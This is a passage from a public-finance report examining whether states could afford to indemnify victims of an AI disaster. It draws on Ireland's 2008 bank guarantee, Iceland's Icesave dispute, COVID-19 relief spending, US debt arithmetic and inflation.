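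Parts of this ranking are debatable. A treaty ranks below a contract because American courts apply a later statute even when it conflicts with an earlier treaty, whereas a breach of contract entitles the other party to damages. But a treaty might be the better protection for a foreign government whose citizens had suffered. A permanent appropriation is also less useful on its own than its rank suggests, because it supplies money without giving anyone a right to it.

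Combining a contract with a permanent appropriation would help, because claimants would get prompt cash and, if Congress repealed the appropriation, a claim for damages. But the damages would come from the Judgment Fund, which Congress can also amend. Congress left the Fund open to the health insurers, though a claim 83 times as large would give it a much stronger reason to exclude AI cases. Congress has no duty to let people sue over its debts, as the majority in *Perry* acknowledged, and a debt that creditors cannot sue over is binding only "upon the conscience of the sovereign". Later in 1935, Congress withdrew its consent to further gold-clause suits.

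The account outside the treasury is the only device that doesn't depend on a later Congress, but it would hold just 1% of the money.

### Paying less without refusing

Courts are most likely to punish an open refusal to pay, so a government short of money would probably look for a less visible breach. Delay is the easiest because it requires no vote. At 3% interest, $1 trillion paid five years late is worth $863 billion, so claimants lose $137 billion. Federal law adds no interest for the period before judgment unless a contract or statute expressly provides it, so the indemnity would have to provide for that interest expressly.

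Congress could also pay the awards and then tax them to recover some of the money. In 1993 it did something similar to companies that had bought failed thrifts, retroactively removing a tax deduction for losses that the government had reimbursed. The Federal Circuit ruled in 2005 that this had breached one buyer's contract, but a victim without a contract would have a weaker case. A special 30% tax on AI awards would return $300 billion to the Treasury without changing the terms of the indemnity. The original law could guard against this by making the awards tax-free and giving claimants damages if that changed.

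Narrowing eligibility might save even more. Congress could do this for future disasters, and the Congressional Research Service noted that Congress could limit new payments under a similar health program to whatever money it chose to provide. Cutting off people who have already suffered losses is legally riskier, but officials may be able to do it without a new law. If the scheme covered only disasters "caused by" an AI system, an administration could decide that human error was the main cause. If no court could review that decision, as under the terrorism program, one official could eliminate a $1 trillion debt, and claimants could not sue for breach because the disaster would not be covered.

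## Ireland in 2008: a guarantee larger than the economy

Ireland kept a promise it could barely afford. On September 30, 2008, its government guaranteed about €440 billion of bank debt, more than twice the country's annual output. Ministers expected to make money from the fees banks paid for the guarantee. Instead, the state put about €64 billion into the banks and needed a rescue loan itself just over two years after giving the guarantee.

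### The night of the decision

Irish banks had lent heavily on property and financed much of that lending with short-term borrowing. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in mid-September 2008, lenders everywhere became reluctant to renew short-term loans. Anglo Irish Bank, the third-largest Irish-controlled bank, was losing funds fastest. By September 29 it could not survive another day without help, according to *The Irish Banking Crisis* (Honohan, Donovan and colleagues, 2010), a report that the new central bank governor led for the finance minister.

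The prime minister, Brian Cowen, and the finance minister, Brian Lenihan, met officials that evening. Nobody took official minutes, so a parliamentary inquiry later had to reconstruct the meeting mostly from participants' memories. According to *The Guarantee* (Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis, 2016), the central bank and the regulator told ministers that all six Irish banks were solvent and only short of cash. The state's debt-management agency doubted this was true of Anglo and wanted to nationalize it, but its two representatives spent the night in an adjoining room and nobody asked them in. A finance official, Kevin Cardiff, passed on their view. Cowen thought nationalization would amount to an open-ended guarantee, whereas an explicit guarantee could have an end date.

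The guarantee expanded during the evening. A draft press release from the central bank described a six-month guarantee of deposits and lending between banks. The final version lasted two years and also covered several kinds of bonds, including dated subordinated debt, whose buyers earn higher interest because they agree to take losses before other creditors. Honohan and colleagues found no other government that had guaranteed such debt during the crisis. They also criticized the decision to cover existing long-term bonds, whose holders couldn't withdraw their money and so couldn't join a run.

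Cabinet members who weren't at the meeting approved the guarantee by telephone between about 1:20 and 1:50 a.m. The announcement had no legal force yet; Parliament passed an enabling law on October 2 and approved the detailed scheme on October 17. In principle ministers could have dropped a bank from the guarantee in the meantime, but depositors had started moving money into Ireland at once. Cardiff told the inquiry that officials were already "beyond the no return point". A US court would not have enforced such an announcement, as the Agent Orange manufacturers' case shows, but breaking it would have restarted the run.

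The government may not have needed to act so quickly. The Joint Committee of Inquiry found that the central bank had arranged enough emergency cash for every bank to open the next morning. More cash might have kept them open until the weekend, when the government could have nationalized Anglo with less disruption. Officials feared that news of emergency lending would spread the panic, and during the meeting they heard that the US Congress had rejected a bank rescue. Honohan and colleagues concluded that some form of guarantee was still the best choice given what officials believed about the banks, but that belief was wrong.

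### Why it looked free

A guarantee can cost nothing if it stops a run. Suppose a bank owes €95 billion and has loans that will eventually bring in €100 billion. If all its creditors demand their money at once, it has to sell the loans quickly, perhaps for €80 billion, and the creditors lose €15 billion. If the state guarantees the debt, the creditors can wait, the loans are repaid in full and the state pays nothing. But if the loans will bring in only €70 billion, the guarantee costs the state €25 billion even if every creditor waits.

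Irish officials thought they had the first kind of bank. According to Honohan and colleagues, they put the contingent liability at over €400 billion and considered a large payout unlikely, but did not try to quantify that risk. The regulator relied on the banks' own returns and on quick reviews by outside firms.

Better information about the banks' loans came too late and was still too optimistic. In the autumn the accounting firm PwC examined the loan books and found that the ten largest borrowers owed the six banks €17.7 billion. One of its stress scenarios projected losses of about €32 billion, half of what the state eventually invested, according to the Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis' *Post-Guarantee Developments* (2016). PwC worked from the banks' unaudited accounts, at a time when the government expected GDP to fall by 1% in 2009, but it fell by about 7%.

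The government planned to charge the banks €2 billion in fees, which made the promise look even better. The Irish Times' *Bailout soundbites* records that Lenihan called it "the cheapest bailout in the world so far" on October 23. Slattery's *Banking crisis how the costs have evolved* reports that the first €1 billion of the fees went on higher interest on the state's own debt. The investment bank Merrill Lynch had warned of this effect before the decision.

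The state also gave up a way to recover losses. The scheme's rules had let the minister recoup the cost of one bank's failure from all the others, much as the US Treasury can recoup terrorism payments from policyholders. The Irish Times' *Irish bailout cheapest in world, says Lenihan* reported that within weeks the finance department told investors no bank would have to cover an unrelated bank's losses. Collecting from the other banks would have weakened them while the state was trying to save them, and collecting from AI developers after a disaster would raise the same problem.

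### What the state paid

The table shows Eurostat's figures for government debt and the average interest rate on ten-year government bonds.

| Year | Debt, % of GDP | Ten-year rate | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 24% | 4.3% | the property boom ends |
| 2008 | 42% | 4.5% | the government guarantees the banks |
| 2009 | 62% | 5.2% | the state nationalizes Anglo and puts the first €11 billion into banks |
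| 2010 | 86% | 5.7% | total capital put in reaches €46.8 billion; Ireland asks for a rescue loan |
| 2011 | 110% | 9.6% | a central bank review leads to another €20 billion for the banks |
| 2012 | 120% | 6.2% | the European Central Bank (ECB) pledges to support euro-area bonds |
| 2013 | 120% | 3.8% | Ireland leaves the rescue program |

The banks caused less than half of the increase in debt. The bailout cost about 40% of a year's GDP, according to The Irish Post's *Ireland sells the last of its AIB shares*, while debt rose by 96 percentage points. Most of the rest came from ordinary deficits as the economy shrank. Ireland's guarantee was exposed to wrong-way risk from the start, because the property crash that ruined the banks also ended the tax revenue that property had produced. In October 2008 the government already expected revenue to fall by 13.7% that year.

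By late 2010 investors would no longer lend to Ireland at rates it could afford. Ireland used the euro, so it couldn't create money to pay its debts. The European Union and the IMF agreed to an €85 billion program, with up to €50 billion for the state's ordinary needs and up to €35 billion for the banks, according to Ask About Ireland's *ECB and the Bailout*. Ireland supplied €17.5 billion of the total from its own reserves.

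The guarantee itself made a profit. By the end of 2021, the state had collected €4.5 billion in fees from this and later guarantee schemes, paid just over €1.1 billion in claims and recovered €1.24 billion from liquidators, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Net cost of banking stabilisation measures*. But because the state had promised to pay the banks' creditors if the banks couldn't, it gave the banks enough capital to pay them. Nearly all the cost of the promise came from providing that capital rather than from claims on the guarantee.

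About a third of that capital, €22.4 billion, came from a fund Ireland had built up to pay future pensions. Using this money meant the state had to borrow less, but it was no longer available for pensions. A government could likewise spend a prefunded account for AI victims on another emergency unless the law protected it.

The auditor's latest full estimate of the net cost, for the end of 2021, is €45.7 billion. The state had invested €66.8 billion. This is more than the usually cited €64 billion, partly because it includes €1.7 billion of shares received instead of dividends. Share sales, fees, dividends and other income reduced the cost, and interest increased it. Anglo and Irish Nationwide, a much smaller lender, accounted for €37.3 billion of net losses. The state made a small profit on Bank of Ireland.

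Share prices have improved since then. When the state sold its last shares in Allied Irish Banks in June 2025, the Department of Finance's *State's shareholding in AIB reduces to zero* (2025) put the state €0.6 billion above break-even on the €29.4 billion it had invested in the three surviving banks. But The Journal, an Irish news site, pointed out that this figure excludes interest on the money borrowed. The figure also excludes the €34.5 billion that went into Anglo and Irish Nationwide, of which the state had recovered only €1.1 billion, according to RTÉ's *How much did the bank bailout cost taxpayers?* (2025).

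The state's last stake is in PTSB, of which it held 57% in 2025. The Austrian bank Bawag has agreed to buy PTSB for €1.6 billion, and the ECB approved the purchase in November 2026, as The Irish Times reported in *European Central Bank grants regulatory approval for Bawag PTSB takeover* (2026). At that price, a 57% stake would bring in about €0.9 billion. The auditor expected annual interest on the remaining debt to be about the same or slightly less.

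### Which creditors lost money

Ireland kept its promise. Depositors and the other creditors it had guaranteed received their money when it was due.

Some senior bondholders, who rank ahead of subordinated ones, received more than the state had promised them. The original guarantee expired in September 2010 and its successor covered only newer borrowing, so many older bonds no longer had state backing. The debt-management agency planned to save €9.1 billion by making bondholders bear some of the losses, but the ECB blocked the plan, according to The Irish Times' *Five things we’ve learned from the report*. The inquiry found that the ECB had threatened to withdraw emergency lending to Irish banks if senior bondholders took losses, according to The Journal's summary. Ireland could hardly defy the ECB, because its banks needed that lending to stay open.

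Subordinated bondholders did lose money, mostly by selling their bonds back to the banks at a discount. By May 2010, subordinated bondholders in the three largest banks had lost €5.1 billion, according to Honohan and colleagues. After the guarantee expired, Anglo offered some of its subordinated bondholders 20 cents on the euro.

Honohan later told the inquiry that the guarantee had left Ireland in "suspended animation for two years". Closing a bank would have made the state immediately liable for all of that bank's guaranteed debt, so the government couldn't restructure Anglo or Irish Nationwide even after it learned how bad their loans were. In his report, Honohan saw a plausible case, with hindsight, for guaranteeing every bank except Anglo. That could have saved money, but it would have driven up the state's borrowing costs and spread losses to other European banks.

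### How risk moves from banks to the state and back

A guarantee lets a bank borrow on the government's credit, so the bank's creditors worry less about the bank and more about the government. If investors then lose confidence in the government, both the guarantee and the government bonds the bank owns lose value. The weakened bank may need more help, which weakens the government further.

Acharya, Drechsler and Schnabl (2014), in *A Pyrrhic Victory?*, modeled this loop and looked for it in the prices of *credit default swaps*, contracts that work like insurance against a borrower's default. At a price of 100 basis points, or 1%, insuring $10 million of debt costs $100,000 a year. The price rises when investors see more risk or demand more for bearing it.

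"A Pyrrhic Victory? Bank Bailouts and Sovereign Credit Risk" compares the prices of credit default swaps, which insure against default, for European banks and governments before, during and after the bailouts of autumn 2008. Between September 27 and October 21, the price fell sharply for banks and rose sharply for governments. When the Irish government announced its guarantee, the price for Irish banks fell overnight from about 400 basis points to 150. The price for the Irish state passed 100 within a month and reached about 400 within six months, the same level as the banks' price before the guarantee.

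From October 22, 2008, to mid-2010, bank and government swap prices tended to move together. This could have happened without guarantees, since bad economic news hurts both banks and governments. Acharya and colleagues therefore controlled for changes in the banks' share prices, which should also fall on bad news. Even then, government swap prices helped explain bank swap prices, as one would expect if the value of the guarantees was changing. The results fit what happened in Ireland, but share prices are an imperfect control and the bailouts came during a worldwide panic, so the study can't isolate the effect of any one guarantee.

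An AI indemnity would create a similar link. A developer could borrow more cheaply because the state had taken over its largest risk, and a hospital could borrow against its claim for compensation. Both would be worse off if investors doubted that the state would pay. The promise might also cost the state money before any disaster. If the example indemnity raised the interest rate on $30 trillion of public debt by 0.01 percentage points, it would eventually cost $3 billion a year, more than three times the expected payout. This report's earlier budget estimates leave out that cost.

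Credit rating agencies try to take guarantees into account before anyone calls on them, but they usually don't add the full amount to public debt. S&P assesses contingent liabilities as part of a government's debt burden, considering the size and strength of the banking system, state-owned companies and other guarantees. Moody's counts banking trouble among the sudden events that could damage a government's credit. If a guaranteed borrower clearly can't pay, the agencies may treat its debt as the government's own.

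S&P took away Ireland's top rating in March 2009 and Moody's followed in July, years before the state paid a claim under its guarantees. Widening budget deficits contributed to both decisions. An agency assessing an AI indemnity would have no bank balance sheets to examine, so it would probably have to rely on the indemnity's ceiling, the state's GDP and its own judgment of the danger.

### How often such promises cost money

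*The Fiscal Costs of Contingent Liabilities*, an IMF working paper (Bova, Ruiz-Arranz and colleagues, 2016), provides the best broad record of cases in which governments had to pay, whether or not they had formally promised to. It counts 230 cases in 80 advanced and emerging economies from 1990 to 2014, or about one per country every nine years. Costs were available for 174 of them.

| Source of the cost | Cases | Average cost, % of GDP | Highest cost, % of GDP |
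|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and other financial firms | 91 | 9.7% | 56.8% |
| Natural disasters | 65 | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| State-owned companies | 32 | 3.0% | 15.1% |
| Legal claims | 9 | 7.9% | 15.3% |
| All cases, including other types | 230 | 6.1% | 56.8% |

Bova and colleagues also found that these costs tend to arrive together and during economic downturns, as they did in Ireland. But the dataset can't show how likely a guarantee is to be called, because it leaves out promises that never cost anything. It is more useful for judging how much governments have had to pay. No case in it closely resembles an AI catastrophe. Natural disasters come closest because the government pays after the damage, but most governments had not promised to compensate every victim.

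### Iceland and the foreign depositors

Iceland's banks collapsed a week after Ireland's guarantee. They had grown twentyfold in seven years, and Honohan and colleagues estimated in 2010 that their losses were almost ten times as large as Ireland's relative to GDP. Iceland's government protected domestic deposits by moving them to new state-owned banks, but let bondholders take heavy losses.

One of the banks, Landsbanki, had also collected savings online from people in Britain and the Netherlands under the name Icesave. The accounts were held at its foreign branches, so they were covered by Iceland's deposit insurance, which European rules required to cover at least €20,000 per person. The insurance fund had far too little money to pay the savers. The British and Dutch governments paid them and asked Iceland to repay about €4 billion, roughly 40% of its GDP. Icelandic voters rejected repayment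 deals in referendums in 2010 and 2011.

The regulator that enforces European market rules in Iceland then took the government to the court of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), which ruled for Iceland in January 2013. The court held that the deposit insurance directive required a state to set up a scheme, but not to pay depositors with public money if the scheme failed in a crisis of that size. It also rejected the argument that Iceland had unlawfully discriminated against foreign savers by rescuing only domestic deposits.

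Iceland could refuse because it had never explicitly guaranteed those accounts, whereas Ireland had named its banks and the debts it would cover. The British and Dutch governments still had their claims repaid in full by early 2016 from Landsbanki's remaining assets, because Iceland had passed an emergency law putting depositors ahead of other creditors. After an AI disaster, a bankrupt developer might leave little to sell. A law that only required developers to set up a compensation fund might therefore leave victims with nothing once the fund ran out, unless it also stated that the government would pay the rest.

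### What Ireland's experience says about an AI indemnity

A bank guarantee differs from an AI indemnity mainly because it can prevent the loss it covers: depositors who believe it stop withdrawing their money. An AI indemnity pays for deaths, destroyed equipment or lost business after they have happened, and confidence in the state can't reverse them. The state also can't recover much of what it pays by selling shares later, as Ireland did with its surviving banks.

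The contrast is weaker for the wider economic damage that Trout and colleagues fear. A promise to pay could calm some of the panic after a disaster, but only if investors thought the state could afford to keep it.

Poor information would probably be a worse problem for AI than it was for Ireland. Irish regulators could have examined the banks' loans, and PwC found out in a few weeks how much a handful of developers owed. Nobody can work out the probability of an engineered pandemic from an AI company's accounts. A state that waited until a disaster to offer compensation would also have to decide in days who was covered and for how much, possibly with the affected companies present. Two Irish banks attended part of the September meeting and argued for a broad guarantee.

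The size of the state's economy matters most. The table applies the example indemnity to a large state with a GDP of $30 trillion, close to that of the United States, and a small one with a GDP of $500 billion.

| Cost of the example indemnity | Large state, % of GDP | Small state, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per year, $0.88 billion | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| Payout of $30 billion | 0.1% | 6% |
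| Payout of $480 billion | 1.6% | 96% |
| Payout of $1 trillion | 3.3% | 200% |

For the large state, even the largest payout is below the average in Bova's dataset, though the disaster itself could harm its economy far more. The small state could easily afford the expected cost, so the promise might look reasonable in its budget. But as a share of GDP, the $480 billion payout would be larger than any case in the dataset and more than twice what Ireland put into its banks.

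A small state that hosts a successful AI developer would have other problems. The developer's customers, and so most victims, would probably live abroad, but the state's taxpayers would have to compensate them. Wrong-way risk would also be severe if the developer paid a large share of the country's taxes.

The state could make its promise affordable by capping each payout at 3.3% of GDP, the large state's maximum. The cap would be about $17 billion, less than the $20 billion that developers bear in the example. The state could instead cover only domestic victims, but foreign governments might then respond as Britain did in October 2008, when it used anti-terrorism legislation to freeze Landsbanki's British assets.

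## COVID-19: how much governments could pay and borrow

Ireland lost access to affordable loans within about two years of guaranteeing its banks. The COVID-19 pandemic tested whether larger states could pay more. In 2020 and 2021 the US Congress passed six relief laws worth about $4.65 trillion, none of which it had promised beforehand. That is more than four times the most the example indemnity could cost for one event.

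### The size of the response

GAO (2025) found that US agencies had spent $4.51 trillion of the $4.65 trillion in relief money by March 2025. The $4.65 trillion equals about 22% of US GDP in 2020 and excludes several tax credits and extra money for Medicare and Medicaid. The IMF's *Database of Country Fiscal Measures in Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) also includes forgone tax revenue, and puts the US response at $5.3 trillion, or 25.5% of GDP, plus $0.5 trillion in loans, guarantees and similar support.

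Governments worldwide had announced $16.9 trillion of COVID-19 measures by September 2021. Extra spending and forgone revenue made up $10.8 trillion, or 10.2% of world GDP, and the United States accounted for nearly half of that. The other $6.1 trillion consisted of loans, guarantees, share purchases and similar support. This $6.1 trillion is a poor measure of what governments paid, because the IMF counted guarantees when governments announced them. Italy announced €579 billion of guarantees, but borrowers had taken up only about a quarter.

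| Country | Extra spending and forgone revenue, % of GDP | Loans, guarantees and similar support, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.5% | 2.4% |
| United Kingdom | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| Germany | 15.3% | 27.8% |
| Ireland | 11.5% | 2.7% |
| India | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| Ethiopia | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Bangladesh | 2.3% | 0.1% |

Poor countries spent less largely because they couldn't borrow more. In the IMF's October 2021 review of public finances, Lizarazo, Piazza and colleagues (2021) report that the average government deficit grew from 3.0% of GDP in 2019 to 10.8% in 2020 in advanced economies, but only from 3.9% to 5.2% in low-income countries. Low-income countries collect little tax and must soon refinance much of their debt, so a rise in interest rates hurts them quickly. According to the IMF, advanced economies and China accounted for more than 90% of the increase in the world's public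 and private debt in 2020.

### How the money reached people

Congress could pay quickly because it mostly used systems that already existed. The Treasury sent households about $860 billion through the tax system, and state unemployment offices paid $687 billion. Businesses got loans through private lenders and didn't have to repay many of the loans if they spent the money on wages and certain other costs.

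The CARES Act, which created several of these programs, became law in March 2020, and April was the first full month in which all the unemployment programs paid benefits. By the end of May the government had paid out $643 billion in the six largest spending areas, according to GAO (2020). By the end of July it had spent $273.5 billion of the $282 billion then available for household payments, HSToday reported. By contrast, the health insurers in the risk corridor dispute waited up to five years for $12 billion.

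The speed came with a lot of fraud. GAO estimated that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion from the unemployment programs. The inspector general of the Small Business Administration identified another $200 billion of potentially fraudulent payments in two business programs. Together these are about 7% of all the relief spending. That percentage is rough, because the unemployment estimate includes regular benefits that the relief laws didn't fund, and not every suspicious loan is fraudulent. But the two estimates leave out fraud in every other program. At the same rate, a $1 trillion AI payout would lose about $70 billion to fraud, more than twice the state's share of the $50 billion disaster.

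None of the large programs had to decide what caused a person's loss or how much an injury was worth, but an AI indemnity would have to decide both.

| System | Basis for payment during COVID-19 | Possible use after an AI disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Tax authority | income and family size | equal emergency payments to households |
| Unemployment offices | a lost job and, for most workers, past earnings | replacing some lost wages |
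| Lenders to small businesses | payroll and certain other costs | keeping damaged companies open |
| Provider Relief Fund | lost revenue and extra costs at health care providers | part of a hospital's claim for business losses |

The Provider Relief Fund comes closest to assessing a claim, because it compensated hospitals and other providers for lost revenue and for supplies they had to buy. But a hospital's accounts can show that its revenue fell by $10 million without showing that a defective AI model caused the loss. For a death, a disabling injury or a destroyed factory, the state would need medical evidence or an appraisal, and someone to hear appeals.

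A sensible scheme might therefore make a first payment through the tax system and pay the rest through a claims office. Sending $5,000 to each of ten million affected households would cost $50 billion. Officials could later subtract the first payment from each household's award, though recovering money from people who turned out to have no claim would be difficult and unpopular.

### The US position in late 2026

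The United States would enter an AI disaster with a large deficit. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, it collected $5.40 trillion and spent $7.40 trillion, according to Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). The only larger deficits on record came during the pandemic. Total debt has passed $40 trillion, but this includes money that one part of the government owes another. Debt held by the public, the better measure of outside borrowing, is $32.3 trillion, or 100% of GDP, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026). The committee, which campaigns for lower deficits, notes that the ratio has been higher only in 1945 and 1946.

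Ma (2026) reports in *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%* that the U.S. government's interest payments, net of the interest it receives, rose 8% to $1.05 trillion. The average rate on the debt was 3.53%, but ten-year bonds now pay more than 5%. More than $10 trillion of debt comes due within 12 months, so the government will soon have to refinance much of its cheap debt at higher rates.

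In February 2026, CBO projected that debt held by the public would reach 108% of GDP in 2030 and 120% in 2036, according to the American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). It projected net interest of $16.2 trillion over ten years, according to the House Budget Committee (2026), about two-thirds of the projected deficits. CBO assumed a ten-year rate of 4.1% for 2026, but rates have been higher than it expected. If they stay about one percentage point above its forecasts, annual interest will reach $2.8 trillion within a decade, compared with the $2.1 trillion CBO projected for 2036.

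Rating agencies are less concerned. S&P kept the United States at AA+, one step below the top rating, with a stable outlook in June, according to Reuters' *S&P affirms ‘AA+’ credit rating for US, cites economic resilience* (2026). Fitch did the same in August, citing the size of the economy, high incomes and the dollar's role as the world's main reserve currency, according to the Austrian news agency APA's *Fitch bestätigt Bonitätsnote der USA mit "AA+"* (2026). S&P relied partly on strong tax revenue, so its rating is exposed to wrong-way risk.

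### What limits borrowing

A state doesn't have to pay off its debt, because it can replace old bonds with new ones indefinitely as long as investors will buy them. It has to stop the debt from growing faster than the economy forever. Debt as a share of GDP changes from one year to the next as follows:

*d*₁ = *d*₀ × (1 + *r*) / (1 + *g*) + *p*

Here *d*₀ is the debt ratio at the start, *d*₁ is the ratio a year later, *r* is the average interest rate on the debt, and *g* is GDP growth including inflation. The primary deficit, *p*, is the deficit excluding interest payments, as a share of GDP.

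In 2026 the US primary deficit was $1.99 trillion minus $1.05 trillion, or about 2.9% of GDP. GDP grew by about 6%, of which about 2 percentage points were real growth and the rest inflation. If those figures stayed the same for another year, the debt ratio would barely move:

100% × 1.0353 / 1.06 + 2.9% = 100.6%

Now suppose that the average interest rate rises to 5% as old bonds mature, and that growth falls to 4%:

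100% × 1.05 / 1.04 + 2.9% = 103.9%

The change in interest and growth adds 3.3 points to the debt ratio in one year. A $1 trillion payout would add 3.1 points, but only once, whereas high interest and slow growth could continue for many years.

Treasury Secretary Bessent is more optimistic, saying in September, "With 3% growth, we grow our way out of this." If he meant real growth, then with 2% inflation GDP would grow by about 5% in total, and the debt ratio would still rise to 101.5% at today's average interest rate. At an average interest rate of 5%, the economy would have to grow by about 8% a year, including inflation, to keep the ratio steady without a smaller primary deficit.

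The government could also raise taxes or cut spending, but there are limits to what voters will accept and how much revenue higher rates can raise. Federal revenue was 16.7% of GDP in 2026. Many European governments collect far more, so the American limit is probably political rather than economic for now. Closing the primary deficit would take about $940 billion a year, and neither Congress nor the president shows much sign of wanting to try.

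A government can reach its borrowing limit early if lenders fear a default. They demand higher interest, which increases the debt and makes a default more likely. This happened to Ireland in 2010, when its debt was 86% of GDP. The United States must refinance $10 trillion within a year, and a one-point increase in the interest rate on that debt would cost about $100 billion annually. That is twice the interest on a $1 trillion payout, so if a payout alarmed investors, the higher rates on old debt could cost more than the interest on the new borrowing.

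### Estimates of how much debt is too much

A single danger level of debt for all countries is not very useful. The best-known estimate from historical data is 90% of GDP, from a 2010 paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, who found much slower growth above that level. Other economists later found a spreadsheet error and disputed how the paper averaged its data, and the sharp drop in growth largely disappeared from the results. Slow growth also raises the debt ratio, so even a real correlation wouldn't prove that debt slows growth. Japan's gross debt was 254% of GDP in 2020, according to Lizarazo and colleagues, nearly three times the level at which Ireland needed rescuing.

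A limit can also be calculated from the debt formula. The government can hold its debt steady if its primary surplus roughly equals the debt multiplied by the gap between the interest rate and growth. Dividing the largest surplus it could sustain by that gap therefore gives the largest debt it could carry. Suppose the United States could sustain a primary surplus of 2% of GDP:

| Interest rate minus growth rate | Largest sustainable debt, % of GDP |
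|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 400% |
| 1 point | 200% |
| 2 points | 100% |

The United States is either far below its borrowing limit or already at it, depending on a difference of one or two percentage points between the interest rate and the growth rate, which nobody can forecast decades ahead. The primary surplus it could sustain is also a guess. Moving from the current primary deficit to a surplus of 2% of GDP would take about $1.6 trillion a year in tax increases and spending cuts. If growth stays above the interest rate, the formula gives no limit, although investors would surely impose one eventually.

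The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in 2023 that US debt could not exceed about 200% of GDP. The estimate relies on a model of how investors behave and assumes they believe Congress will eventually reduce deficits. If they stopped believing this, the limit would be lower.

### Where the example indemnity falls

The table shows the effect of the United States borrowing the full amount of three possible payouts at 5% interest. It holds GDP, revenue and the interest rate on other debt constant, which is optimistic after a disaster.

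| Payout | % of GDP | Debt afterwards, % of GDP | Interest per year | Interest as a share of 2026 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion, the limit of the state's promise | 3.1% | 103% | $50 billion | 0.9% |
| $5 trillion, the whole loss in the largest disaster | 15.5% | 115% | $250 billion | 4.6% |
| $32.3 trillion, one year's GDP | 100% | 200% | $1.6 trillion | 30% |

The United States could almost certainly borrow $1 trillion, since it already borrows that much about every six months. Adding the $800 billion of lost tax revenue assumed in the earlier disclosure example would bring the total to 5.6% of GDP, well below what Congress provided during the pandemic.

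The full $5 trillion would also be a smaller share of GDP than the COVID-19 response was. Paying it would bring the debt close to the level CBO projected for 2036, but a decade early. The United States could therefore borrow more than the $1 trillion ceiling on the state's share, at least if its economy survived the disaster in reasonable shape. Congress might still want a ceiling to keep developers careful, or to avoid promising a payment that a later Congress would refuse to make.

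No state could credibly promise to pay in full for a loss equal to one year's GDP. Such a loss would be about seven times the size of the US relief laws in dollars. The highest direct spending in the IMF database was 45% of GDP, in Macao. Together with existing interest, the annual bill would take up nearly half of US federal revenue, and the debt would immediately reach Penn Wharton's limit.

### Why COVID-19 is an imperfect test

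The pandemic probably makes borrowing look easier than it would be after some AI disasters. It killed more than a million Americans, but it left factories, power lines and computer networks intact, so most people could return to work once conditions improved. The US economy and tax revenue recovered quickly. An AI-enabled attack that destroyed infrastructure could leave the state with less to tax for years.

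Borrowing was also unusually cheap. The average interest rate on US debt in 2021 was less than half the 2026 rate, and central banks helped keep it down by buying large amounts of government bonds. The government's annual interest bill stayed around $350 billion from 2018 to 2021 despite trillions in new debt, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget. It is now three times that. An indemnity written in 2021 would have looked much cheaper to finance than it does today.

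Rich countries never found out how much they could have borrowed during the pandemic. Governments ended their programs mainly because the emergency had eased, and investors were still willing to lend. The United States has since borrowed trillions of dollars more, at higher interest rates and without a comparable emergency, so its limit in 2020 must have been well above what it borrowed then. The later borrowing has used up some of that spare capacity.

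Low-income countries had less choice in 2020 because lenders were already restricting their borrowing, and many people needed help that their governments couldn't finance. If an AI model built in a rich country caused a disaster in one of these countries, the local government probably couldn't afford to compensate victims. Their compensation would then depend on whether the developer's home country had agreed to cover losses abroad.

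## The inflation of 2021 to 2023: the limits of paying in a state's own currency

Lenders limited how much low-income countries could borrow in 2020. The United States, Britain and Japan were in a stronger position because they borrow mostly in currencies their own central banks create. People often say that such a state can always pay.

A state can always pay claims fixed in its own currency, but only in a narrow sense. The US government can't run out of dollars to pay a hospital the $10 million it owes, though Congress could choose not to appropriate the money. But the government can't guarantee how much the $10 million will buy. US inflation rose from 1.66% in February 2020 to a 40-year high of 7.25% in June 2022, and was 2.74% in August 2025, according to Kevin Lansing, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Prices kept rising after inflation fell, only more slowly,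 so anyone whose payment was fixed in 2020 lost purchasing power for good.

### How a payment can raise prices

Suppose the US government pays $1 trillion to victims of an AI disaster without raising taxes or cutting other spending. The Treasury first sells $1 trillion of bonds to large banks, which resell them to investors. This creates no new money, because the investors' cash goes to the Treasury and then to the victims.

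Investors may want a higher interest rate before they hold that many more bonds. The central bank can keep the rate down by buying bonds from them. It pays with newly created reserves, which are deposits that commercial banks hold at the central bank, and the sellers receive money in their bank accounts. Economists call it *monetary financing* when a central bank creates money to fund government spending and never intends to withdraw it. If the central bank plans to sell the bonds later, the new money is temporary, at least in principle.

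The victims then spend their awards, and builders and factories produce more if they can. If they are already working at full capacity, or the disaster has destroyed their equipment, customers compete for the same goods and prices rise.

Creating reserves also costs the state money. Central banks now pay interest on them at a rate that can change overnight, which is why the Bank of England's gilt purchases became expensive for the British Treasury.

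### March 2020 and September 2022

Investors usually buy US government bonds in a crisis, which lowers the interest rate. In March 2020 they sold them instead, and the ten-year rate rose by 0.64 percentage points between March 9 and 18, according to Vissing-Jorgensen's *The Treasury Market in Spring 2020 and the Response of the Federal Reserve*. The Federal Reserve bought $1 trillion of government bonds that quarter, more than in any of its three bond-buying programs after the 2008 crisis. Vissing-Jorgensen concludes that the purchases brought rates down, partly on the evidence that rates reversed when the Fed sped up its buying on March 19. The Fed's earlier announcement had a smaller effect on rates.

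According to a summary of her work in the Bank for International Settlements' *Bond markets and central banks*, she attributes the selling to mutual funds and other investors that needed cash, not to fear of inflation or default. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, sees the selling as a warning about public finances that the Fed mistook for a technical fault. Gómez-Cram, Kung and Lustig (2024), in *Government Debt in Mature Economies. Safe or Risky?*, linked increases in rates during the pandemic to bad news about future budget surpluses. Cieslak (2024), in *Discussion of R. Gomez-Cram, H. Kung, and H. Lustig*, replies that investors were reacting to a central bank they thought was too slow to fight inflation, not to a lasting change in how safe the debt was.

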